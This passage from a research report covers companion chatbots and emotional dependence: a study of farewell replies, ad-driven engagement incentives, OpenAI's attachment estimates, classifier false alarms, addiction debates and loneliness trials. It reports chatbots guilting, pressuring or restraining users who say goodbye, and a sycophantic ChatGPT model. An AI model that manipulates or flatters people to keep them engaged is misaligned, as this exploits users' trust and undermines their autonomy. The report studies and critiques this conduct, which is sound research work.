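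The researchers then tested six popular apps. On each app, a language model played the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a character and then saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and classed them as manipulative if they made the user feel guilty, withheld something interesting, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or refused to let the user go. They found 118 manipulative replies on PolyBuzz, 114 on Talkie, 62 on Replika, 53 on Character.AI and 27 on Chai. Across these five apps, that was 374 out of 1,000 replies, or 37 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support with wellbeing, produced none.

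The most common type of manipulative reply, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, so the 37 per cent includes some fairly mild remarks. At the other extreme, about one manipulative reply in eight described holding the user back or forbidding them to leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a user who has chosen to talk to a jealous character may expect a possessive reply.

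De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the team had built, then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

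| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

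All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. The largest effect was a reported 14-fold increase in engagement, but the ratio is that high because people who received a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. The difference was a little over three messages and 80 seconds. A plain goodbye also gives people nothing to respond to, so an ordinary friendly question might have kept some of them too.

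The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Many were being polite, others were curious, especially when the chatbot had hinted that it had more to say, and some were annoyed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it does not seem to depend on a bond with the chatbot.

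Replies that keep people chatting longer may also make them less likely to return. Clingy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit the app. Hinting at "one more thing" kept them longest without this effect, so a company that cared only about use would have most reason to choose it. But nobody tracked whether these people came back the next day.

### Subscriptions and advertising

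Most of these apps make more money when people use them more. When De Freitas and colleagues tested them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and every app except Flourish sold paid extras. The business is still fairly small. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, cites estimates that 337 companion products were earning money in 2025 and would bring in just over $120 million that year. *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), which argues that these apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into something to sell, cites a forecast of about $141 billion by 2030. The two figures are so far apart that they are almost certainly based on different definitions of the market.

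Companies that make general-purpose assistants have more mixed incentives. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $17 from someone who sends 300 messages a month and $5 from someone who sends 1,500. It wants both to renew, and people who depend on a chatbot presumably renew more often, but it gains nothing directly from a longer conversation. Now suppose the same two people use a free version with advertisements worth two cents a message. After the cost of answering, the company makes $3 from the first person and $15 from the second. Advertising therefore gives the company a direct reason to want more messages, which a flat subscription does not.

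These numbers are invented, and advertisers may pay more for a question about mattresses than for an hour-long conversation about a divorce. But the difference matters for ChatGPT, which for years relied mainly on subscriptions. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT and said that it does not optimise the product for the time people spend on it.

OpenAI's account of the April update gives a fuller list of what its training rewards: answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec and liked by users. The list doesn't include time spent using the chatbot, though rewarding answers that people like may increase it.

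Companion app makers have said less. WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* reported that Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not answer its questions about the farewell study, and that Character.AI said it had not reviewed the work.

### Incentive and intent

A company has an incentive to keep people talking to its chatbot if it would gain from doing so. It intends this effect if somebody there knew about it and wanted it, or at least chose to leave it in place. The evidence for incentives is strong, particularly for apps that earn money from advertising. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that such an app is "tempted" to act when a user says goodbye. The evidence that companies planned this is much weaker.

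Manipulative farewells could come from a developer's written instructions, from training on long conversations, or from the fiction and online chat in the model's original training data. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know which is responsible, or whether the designers are aware of the replies. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without manipulative farewells, but it has a different purpose and a single character, so it does not prove that the other companies chose to use them. The number of manipulative replies also does not closely track advertising. Chai carried advertisements and had the fewest manipulative replies of the other five apps, while Replika carried no advertisements and produced more than twice as many.

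Vecchione and colleagues go further and describe general-purpose assistants as "optimized to deepen engagement", but their interviews with users contain no evidence from inside the companies. In the April case, the public record suggests poor judgement more than a plan. OpenAI released a sycophantic model because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts, and then withdrew it within days. A company determined above all to keep people talking would have had less reason to withdraw the model, although doing so also protected OpenAI's reputation.

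Internal documents would settle the question better than any study of users. An instruction to delay departing users would be direct evidence of intent, as would a decision to release a version after a test showed that it increased dependence. Repeating the farewell test would also help, because the results are now public. In 2025 the companies could plausibly say that they had not noticed what their characters were doing, but that explanation is harder to accept from any company whose characters still do it.

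## When does heavy use become dependence, and how common is it?

Heavy use becomes emotional dependence when someone relies on a chatbot for comfort or company, finds it hard to cut back, and lets it take the place of other people. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. About 26 per cent of the young Americans surveyed by Milton and colleagues, all weekly users, said they felt dependent. The figures differ largely because OpenAI was looking for an unhealthy bond, while many of the young people meant that they relied on a chatbot to do their schoolwork or make decisions.

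Usage records alone cannot show who is dependent, because similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment or heavy emotional reliance, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Researchers therefore also use questionnaires and software that checks conversations for emotional signs.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most questionnaires on chatbot dependence draw on research into other kinds of dependence. Some adapt scales for addiction to smartphones, social media or the internet. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, covers preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and use of the chatbot to change one's mood. The Affective Dependence Scale comes from research on people who depend too heavily on a partner, and chatbot researchers adapt it by replacing the partner with the chatbot.

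Milton and colleagues gave their 290 participants items from several of these scales. The table shows the median answers of the 74 who said they felt dependent and the 216 who did not. A score of 1 is the strongest disagreement.

| Item | Highest possible score | Felt dependent | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
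| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The 74 people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements researchers use to detect dependence, and their overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. People who felt more dependent tended to score higher (correlations ran from 0.39 to 0.50), but a researcher who counted only people who agreed with the statements would have missed most of the 74.

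The participants' descriptions help explain the mismatch. They associated dependence with using a chatbot constantly, saving effort, and handing over their thinking to it. One had relied entirely on AI to pass a maths class. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. A third felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship.

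Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers need to rethink what dependence on AI means. That seems right for functional dependence, where people rely on a chatbot to get things done. The objection is weaker against scales of emotional dependence, whose low scores may be accurate for this group, because people can rely on a tool without being emotionally attached to it.

Existing scales can also fail to distinguish the two kinds of dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questions modelled on the symptoms of addiction may pick up both. For instance, a student who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before a deadline would score for withdrawal. The review also warns that scales focused on strong emotional bonds may not measure dependence at all.

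The two groups differed clearly in how often they used chatbots and how much their use grew, but not in how long their sessions lasted. Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws on companion chatbots that treat long sessions as the warning sign. But they reported only large differences (a d above 0.7), so session length could still matter moderately.

### What software can detect

Companies can look for signs of dependence in users' conversations with chatbots. In the first large study of this kind, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. The questions include whether the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, whether the user would rather discuss feelings with it than with people, and whether the chatbot calls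 the user by a pet name.

Five broad classifiers check for themes such as loneliness or possible dependence. The other 20 check for more specific signs, and the software runs them only when a related broad classifier has found something. This saves a great deal of computing, but the software never runs the specific classifiers on conversations that the broad ones have wrongly ruled out.

Long conversations are also more likely to be mislabelled as emotional if software checks every message and counts a conversation as emotional after a single hit. If the software wrongly flags one message in 100, and its errors are independent, a ten-message conversation has about a 10 per cent chance of being mislabelled and a 100-message conversation has about a 63 per cent chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this method would make them look more emotional than they are. Phang and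 colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis of ChatGPT by having the model judge each conversation as a whole.

Usage logs are simpler, but even time is hard to measure when people type. In a trial OpenAI ran with MIT, researchers counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute and otherwise assumed 15 seconds. Ten minutes spent writing a painful message would therefore count as 15 seconds.

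### OpenAI's study of its heaviest users

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran their classifiers on more than three million conversations, surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before this work, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

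The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. In an early check of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers detected signs of emotional use three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But people who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak, and the trial with MIT found no clear evidence that voice itself made users more emotional.

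Each day, the software picked out the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and anyone picked once stayed in the "power users" group for the rest of the study. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of other voice users. Every classifier flagged the power users' conversations more often, and some, including the one for pet names, flagged them more than twice as often.

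Even among power users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. The researchers ranked the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English, separately for each classifier, by how often it flagged their conversations. For the majority of users, most classifiers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, or none. Only the top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half of theirs flagged.

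This finding concerns about 600 people in a group that was already extreme, not the top tenth of all ChatGPT users. More than 400 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The top tenth also differed between classifiers, so the people who sought comfort most often were not necessarily those whose chatbots used pet names. The study shows that emotional use is very unevenly spread, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are dependent.

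Power users and other users differed much less in the survey than in their conversations. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who used only the app.

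Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classified conversations for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more affection towards it and sought more support from it in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. Custom instructions made no meaningful difference to how often emotional signs appeared.

The researchers also checked whether individual users became more emotional over time. Most of those with at least 14 days of use stayed level or became less emotional, and a small number became more so. However, people were included only after a day of exceptionally heavy use, so the study missed whatever had led up to it. Someone who had grown attached to ChatGPT over the previous six months could show no change in the data.

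### The 0.15 per cent estimate

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company calls this emotional reliance, a category that combines parts of emotional dependence and problematic use.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million weekly users |
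|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

OpenAI gave percentages without a user total, so the numbers of people here are calculated from the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. If the share of attached users had stayed the same, it would have amounted to 1.35 million people by February 2026, when OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users.

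The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several of these signs. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. None of the figures shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are already ill or in despair.

A weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the yearly total is also about 1.2 million. If many people do so for a week or two after a divorce and then stop, the yearly total is much higher, but fewer of them are dependent in any lasting sense. OpenAI has not said which is closer to the truth.

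The share of messages gives a rough idea of how often the signs appear. Dividing 0.03 by 0.15 gives 0.2, so the typical attached user sends about a fifth as many messages showing attachment as an average user sends messages of any kind. The average user sends about 25 messages a week, so that is about five. An attached person who writes five times as much as average would therefore show attachment in only one message in 25, and the rest may look ordinary.

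### False alarms

OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. One reason is the problem of false alarms, which also affects counts of mental-health conversations and gets worse as the thing being counted becomes rarer. The share of a classifier's flags that are correct is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of users who really are attached, *s* is the share of those users that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of everybody else that it wrongly flags.

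If 0.15 per cent of users are attached, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, only about 57 per cent of the people it flags are attached. Out of a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who are attached and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 998,500. OpenAI has not published its accuracy rates, so the 90 and 0.1 per cent figures are illustrative.

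The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

| Unattached users wrongly flagged | People flagged per million | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,450 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 2,350 | 57% |
| 1% | 11,335 | 12% |

OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its headline figure of 0.15 per cent for false alarms. If that figure is the share the classifier flagged, and the illustrative error rates apply, the true share is about 0.056 per cent, or some 445,000 people out of 800 million. With a false-alarm rate of 0.15 per cent, the classifier could produce the whole figure even if nobody were attached.

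The estimate could also be too low, because some people never write anything that reveals their attachment. If a classifier flagged no one wrongly but missed half of the attached users, the estimate would be 0.15 per cent when the true share was 0.3 per cent, or 2.4 million people.

So, as a rough guide, probably well under 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users show this kind of attachment in a given week, or somewhere between hundreds of thousands and a few million people. The estimate is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's main model.

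### Three patterns of compulsive use

Counting emotional bonds leaves out people who cannot stop using a chatbot but feel nothing for it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use as addictive. It identifies three patterns: escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and the epistemic rabbit hole.

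Escapist role-play was the most common, with 125 entries. People became absorbed in stories and characters they had made with a chatbot and came to prefer them to ordinary life. One person had built a world where nothing went wrong and they controlled everything. Several already daydreamed so much that it interfered with their lives, and said chatbots had made this worse by giving the daydreams a voice.

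In the 86 entries on pseudosocial companionship, people had bonded with a chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner. Loneliness and the chatbot's constant approval both came up often. Some apps also made it harder to leave. Character.AI, for example, warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Only 13 entries described the epistemic rabbit hole, in which people kept asking questions and told themselves they were being productive. One person reported brain fog and a loss of attention that years of gaming and web browsing had never caused. These people were seeking information, and most would probably not count as emotionally attached under OpenAI's definition.

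The other 110 entries lacked enough detail to be sorted. Shen and colleagues think the three patterns share a cause they call the "AI genie": people can get exactly what they want from a chatbot with almost no effort. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the team suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame.

The sizes of the three groups are weak evidence of how common each pattern is among chatbot users, because the researchers found the entries by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", in forums that included ones about addiction. People who spend too long on Character.AI can find a forum for that problem, so they may be overrepresented compared with people who ask ChatGPT too many questions, who may not see their use as a problem. The sample also ended in April 2025. The patterns are more useful for showing that a single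 questionnaire about love or loneliness will miss many of the people who say they cannot stop.

### Teenagers

Teenagers' accounts of chatbot use show a similar mixture. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities down to 3,930 that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. They analysed 17,053 quotations from these posts.

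The writers said companion chatbots comforted them and let them explore who they were or rehearse difficult conversations. They also described dependence, withdrawal from friends and trouble at school. They could feel guilty towards a chatbot or grieve for it even though they knew it was artificial.

According to Namvarpour and colleagues, people feel they have a real relationship with a chatbot because it responds to what they have just said, its memory gives them a shared history, and it seems to have its own personality.

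The study can't show how common dependence is among teenagers, because its filters favoured posts about dependence. Posts scored extra points if they combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the instructions for choosing quotations gave priority to dependence and difficulty stopping. Nobody verified the writers' ages, either. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The model relied partly on mentions of school and parents, so teenagers who wrote only about their chatbot were probably the easiest to miss.

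Namvarpour and colleagues suggest judging teenagers' use by what it displaces, such as sleep, schoolwork, time with friends and practice at handling disagreements. By that test, a girl who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day but still sees her friends and does her homework is a heavy user without a clear problem, while a boy who talks to one for 40 minutes at three in the morning on school nights may have a serious one.

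### Is it an addiction?

Shen and colleagues think the word "addiction" is justified. They compare users' accounts with a well-known model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which has six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, conflicts with the rest of their life, must increase to have the same effect (tolerance), leaves them feeling bad when they stop, and draws them back after they quit.

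Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. In 55 per cent of these, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts; in 32 per cent, use conflicted with other parts of life; in 23 per cent, the person went back to it after trying to cut down; and in 19 per cent, the person experienced withdrawal. One person repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. That goes well beyond enthusiasm, but the most common symptom is also the least specific, since a new hobby or relationship can dominate a person's thoughts too. The researchers' list of symptoms does not include tolerance.

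Other researchers see a resemblance to addiction without claiming a diagnosis. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but accepts that they may not amount to a clinical condition. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint, so it offers a framework for research more than evidence that the disorder exists.

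*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the concept of "ChatGPT addiction". Shen and colleagues summarise the critics' objection as a lack of evidence that people suffer harm or can no longer function normally. Scales borrowed from addiction research make this problem worse, because researchers who ask only about symptoms of addiction will describe whatever they find in those terms.

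Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on the strictest test so far, a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough with their support to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Sadness at losing a chatbot meets only the last of these criteria. The studies may therefore show an emotional bond, which is attachment in the everyday sense, but not attachment as the theory defines it. For addiction, the reviewers looked for loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued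 use despite conflict and harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance or to manage one's mood is not enough by itself.

Dolan reports that the records of the review's original literature search had been lost, so the team had to check and rebuild its list of studies, and it does not claim the list is complete. The list covers work up to 2025, so it leaves out Shen and colleagues' later study, and it mixes modern chatbots with robots and older scripted programs. The review's finding that 12 studies did not establish addiction does not show that nobody is addicted.

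The two sides disagree mainly about what individual cases prove. Some people say that they cannot stop and that their lives are suffering. To show that this is a separate disorder, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as depression or a long-standing problem with daydreaming, and establish that the behaviour lasts. For comparison, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, normally over 12 months. A Reddit post can't establish most of that. "Problematic use" is the safer term for now, because it describes the harm without implying that the chatbot has caused a new illness.

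## Does heavy use make people lonelier, or do lonely people use chatbots more?

Both are probably true, although the effects look small. A study that followed adults for a year found that those who felt less connected to other people later used chatbots more for company. In a month-long trial of 12,365 French adults, those asked to have a personal conversation with AI every day ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual. But a single conversation with a friendly chatbot tends to make people feel less lonely for a while.

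### Four explanations for one finding

When a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier than light users, the use may have caused the loneliness, the loneliness may have caused the use, or something else may have caused both. Each may also cause the other, so that a lonely person turns to a chatbot, sees fewer people and becomes lonelier.

The survey could produce the same result even if chatbots helped. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, because pain is their reason for taking them. In the same way, a chatbot could make its users less lonely and still leave them lonelier than people who never wanted one.

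A randomised trial can test whether chatbot use causes loneliness. Trials are much less useful for testing whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, because researchers can't ethically make people lonely for months. To study that, they follow the same people over time and check whether loneliness or chatbot use changes first.

It also matters whether researchers measure loneliness or isolation, because a chatbot might reduce one and increase the other. Loneliness is a feeling, and someone can have it in a crowded house. Isolation is a lack of contact with other people, which researchers can measure by counting meals eaten alone or visits to friends.

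### Relief after one conversation

The most favourable results for chatbots come from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and report how lonely they felt. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it a little. A chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced loneliness the most, by about as much as talking to another person did.

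The comparison with the useless chatbot shows that typing to a machine for fifteen minutes is not enough to produce the effect. In a further study, people talked to the friendly version every day for a week and reported similar relief. But feeling less lonely right after a pleasant conversation doesn't show that someone will be less lonely a month later.

In a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC), students texted with a supportive chatbot, texted with another student picked at random, or kept a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot eased negative moods, but only the students who had texted another student were less lonely by the end. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

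Li suggests that people also need the chance to support someone else, which a chatbot doesn't give them. Students did respond in kind more often to a person than to the chatbot, but the trial did not test this separately from the other differences between a person and a chatbot. Another student can also become a friend. After the study ended, students paired with a person were the most likely to keep texting or writing, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group.

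### The MIT–OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine versions of a daily conversation with ChatGPT. Each version paired one of three modes with one of three types of conversation. People typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

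The researchers asked participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The current version of the paper finds no significant effect from the assigned mode or conversation type. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever mode or conversation type they were assigned.

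The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, had reported that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that these advantages diminished at high levels of use. The analysis behind this compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which can produce an apparent benefit where none exists. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group but typical of the engaging-voice group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will look better in that comparison even if it has no effect on loneliness.

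The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is hard to interpret because the researchers assigned each person a type of chatbot at random but let people decide how long to talk. The analysis took account of how lonely people were at the start, so the link is not just a result of lonelier people using the chatbot more. But it could not account for everything that happened during the month. For example, a woman whose husband leaves in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and finish the study much lonelier, even if the chatbot did not contribute to her loneliness.

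The engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for about 40 per cent longer than text did, without a detectable increase in loneliness. This suggests that extra use doesn't make people much lonelier, but the evidence is weak because the difference was less than two minutes a day and the voice might have had some benefit that cancelled out the harm.

In the first version's analysis, loneliness fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could have caused either change.

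### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include people who used no chatbot. This is the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. Participants had to spend at least ten minutes a day either using the companion, Replika, or playing Wordle and other New York Times games. The two Princeton researchers checked daily screenshots to make sure they did. Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games.

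At the end of the trial, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score that covers friendships, family and belonging. The trial had too few people to have a good chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. A large effect over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but there could still have been a small one in either direction.

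The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.95 out of five, compared with 1.5 for the group that played word games). The difference had disappeared by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people want human company, or left them wanting something it didn't provide. Chance may also explain the difference, because the researchers compared several measures at several times.

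People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But their answers to a questionnaire on social health showed no matching change. Either the questionnaire missed a real benefit, or people who like a chatbot also judge its effects more favourably.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered questions about their habits. Forty of the word-game players (62 per cent) had kept playing after the study, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22 per cent) who had kept chatting. At the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing and six were still chatting. This counts against the idea that a companion app will hook almost anyone who tries it. It is less informative about people who download Replika because they want a companion, since the participants had not chosen it. The New York Times games are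 also a demanding comparison, because a new puzzle each day gives players a reason to return.

### The French trial

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a far larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which for some included using AI. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone.

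Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they enjoyed their AI conversations, and on average rated them as more pleasant than the comparison group did. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and so leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

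This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness, and it comes from a large randomised trial whose comparison group had no assigned chatbot use. The other trials do not contradict it, because they either were too small to detect a slight effect or gave everybody a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, found that a chatbot's warmth made no difference to loneliness, but both groups they compared used a chatbot.

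Even a very small effect can be reliable in a trial of this size. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), their registration of the trial, the researchers planned for 10,000 people, expected a fifth to drop out, and calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. That difference would put about 52 per cent of the chatbot group above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

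The cause may also have been the daily task more than the AI. People who bring up personal matters every day for a month may dwell on what is wrong with their lives, and the comparison group had no such exercise. Having that group write about themselves in a diary would have tested this. Li and colleagues' trial had a journal group, but its main result was that a human partner reduced loneliness, not that the chatbot increased it.

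Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. This could easily have affected how they answered a question about feeling left out. It is a less plausible explanation for the extra dinners eaten alone, although participants reported those themselves too.

### How a panel study works

A panel study asks the same people the same questions several times. Researchers can then check whether chatbot use in spring predicts loneliness in summer after taking account of how lonely each person already was. In its simplest form, the calculation is

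*L*(summer) = *a* + *b* × *L*(spring) + *c* × *U*(spring) + error

where *L* is loneliness and *U* is chatbot use. If *c* is above zero, people who used chatbots more in spring were lonelier in summer than others who had been equally lonely in spring. A second calculation swaps the two, to see whether loneliness in spring predicts use in summer.

A stricter version compares people with themselves over time. Take a man who usually rates his isolation at 3 out of 7 and talks to a chatbot about once a month. If he talks to it every week in spring and rates his isolation at 4 in summer, that suggests use comes first. If his isolation rises in spring and his use rises in summer, that suggests isolation comes first. This method removes the influence of anything about him that stays the same, such as shyness or living in a remote village, because his usual levels already reflect it.

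Neither version removes the influence of circumstances that change over time. If the man's marriage breaks down in spring, he may turn to a chatbot at once but feel most alone months later, when people have stopped offering sympathy. His chatbot use would then come before the worst of his loneliness, even though the separation caused both. Researchers can adjust for such events only if they think to ask about them.

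Surveys spaced far apart can also miss the order of events. Someone might feel lonely on Monday and open an app on Tuesday, long before the next questionnaire. Separately, a person who answers one survey carelessly may seem to have changed by the next.

### Twelve months of surveys

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used this approach, surveying adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, including for regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions.

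The study found links in both directions, but they depended on the measure. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader, more stable measure of how connected people felt, feeling less connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

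The evidence that loneliness leads to use is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence for the reverse, since it comes from the better measure. Answers to a single question depend more on passing mood, but they may also reveal something that a broader scale misses, because a person can have as many friends as before and still feel emotionally alone. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and caution against drawing strong conclusions.

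The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked major life events, so they could partly account for something like a broken marriage. A gradual change, such as drifting away from a group of friends, is harder to record this way.

### Companions, disclosure and well-being

Character.AI users are a more extreme group than the general public. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of them in the United States for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They measured well-being by combining answers to six questions on loneliness, belonging, support from others, life satisfaction, good moods and bad moods.

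The researchers identified companionship in three ways. They asked participants to pick their main purpose from a list, classified participants' descriptions of the relationship, and worked out what share of 237 people's donated chats were about companionship. In the table, the first column of figures shows how many points higher or lower well-being was when people used chatbots for companionship. The other columns show how much that difference changed among people who used chatbots more intensely or told them more. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

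| How researchers identified companionship | Difference in well-being | Change with more intense use | Change with more disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | −0.48* | −0.31* | −0.38* |
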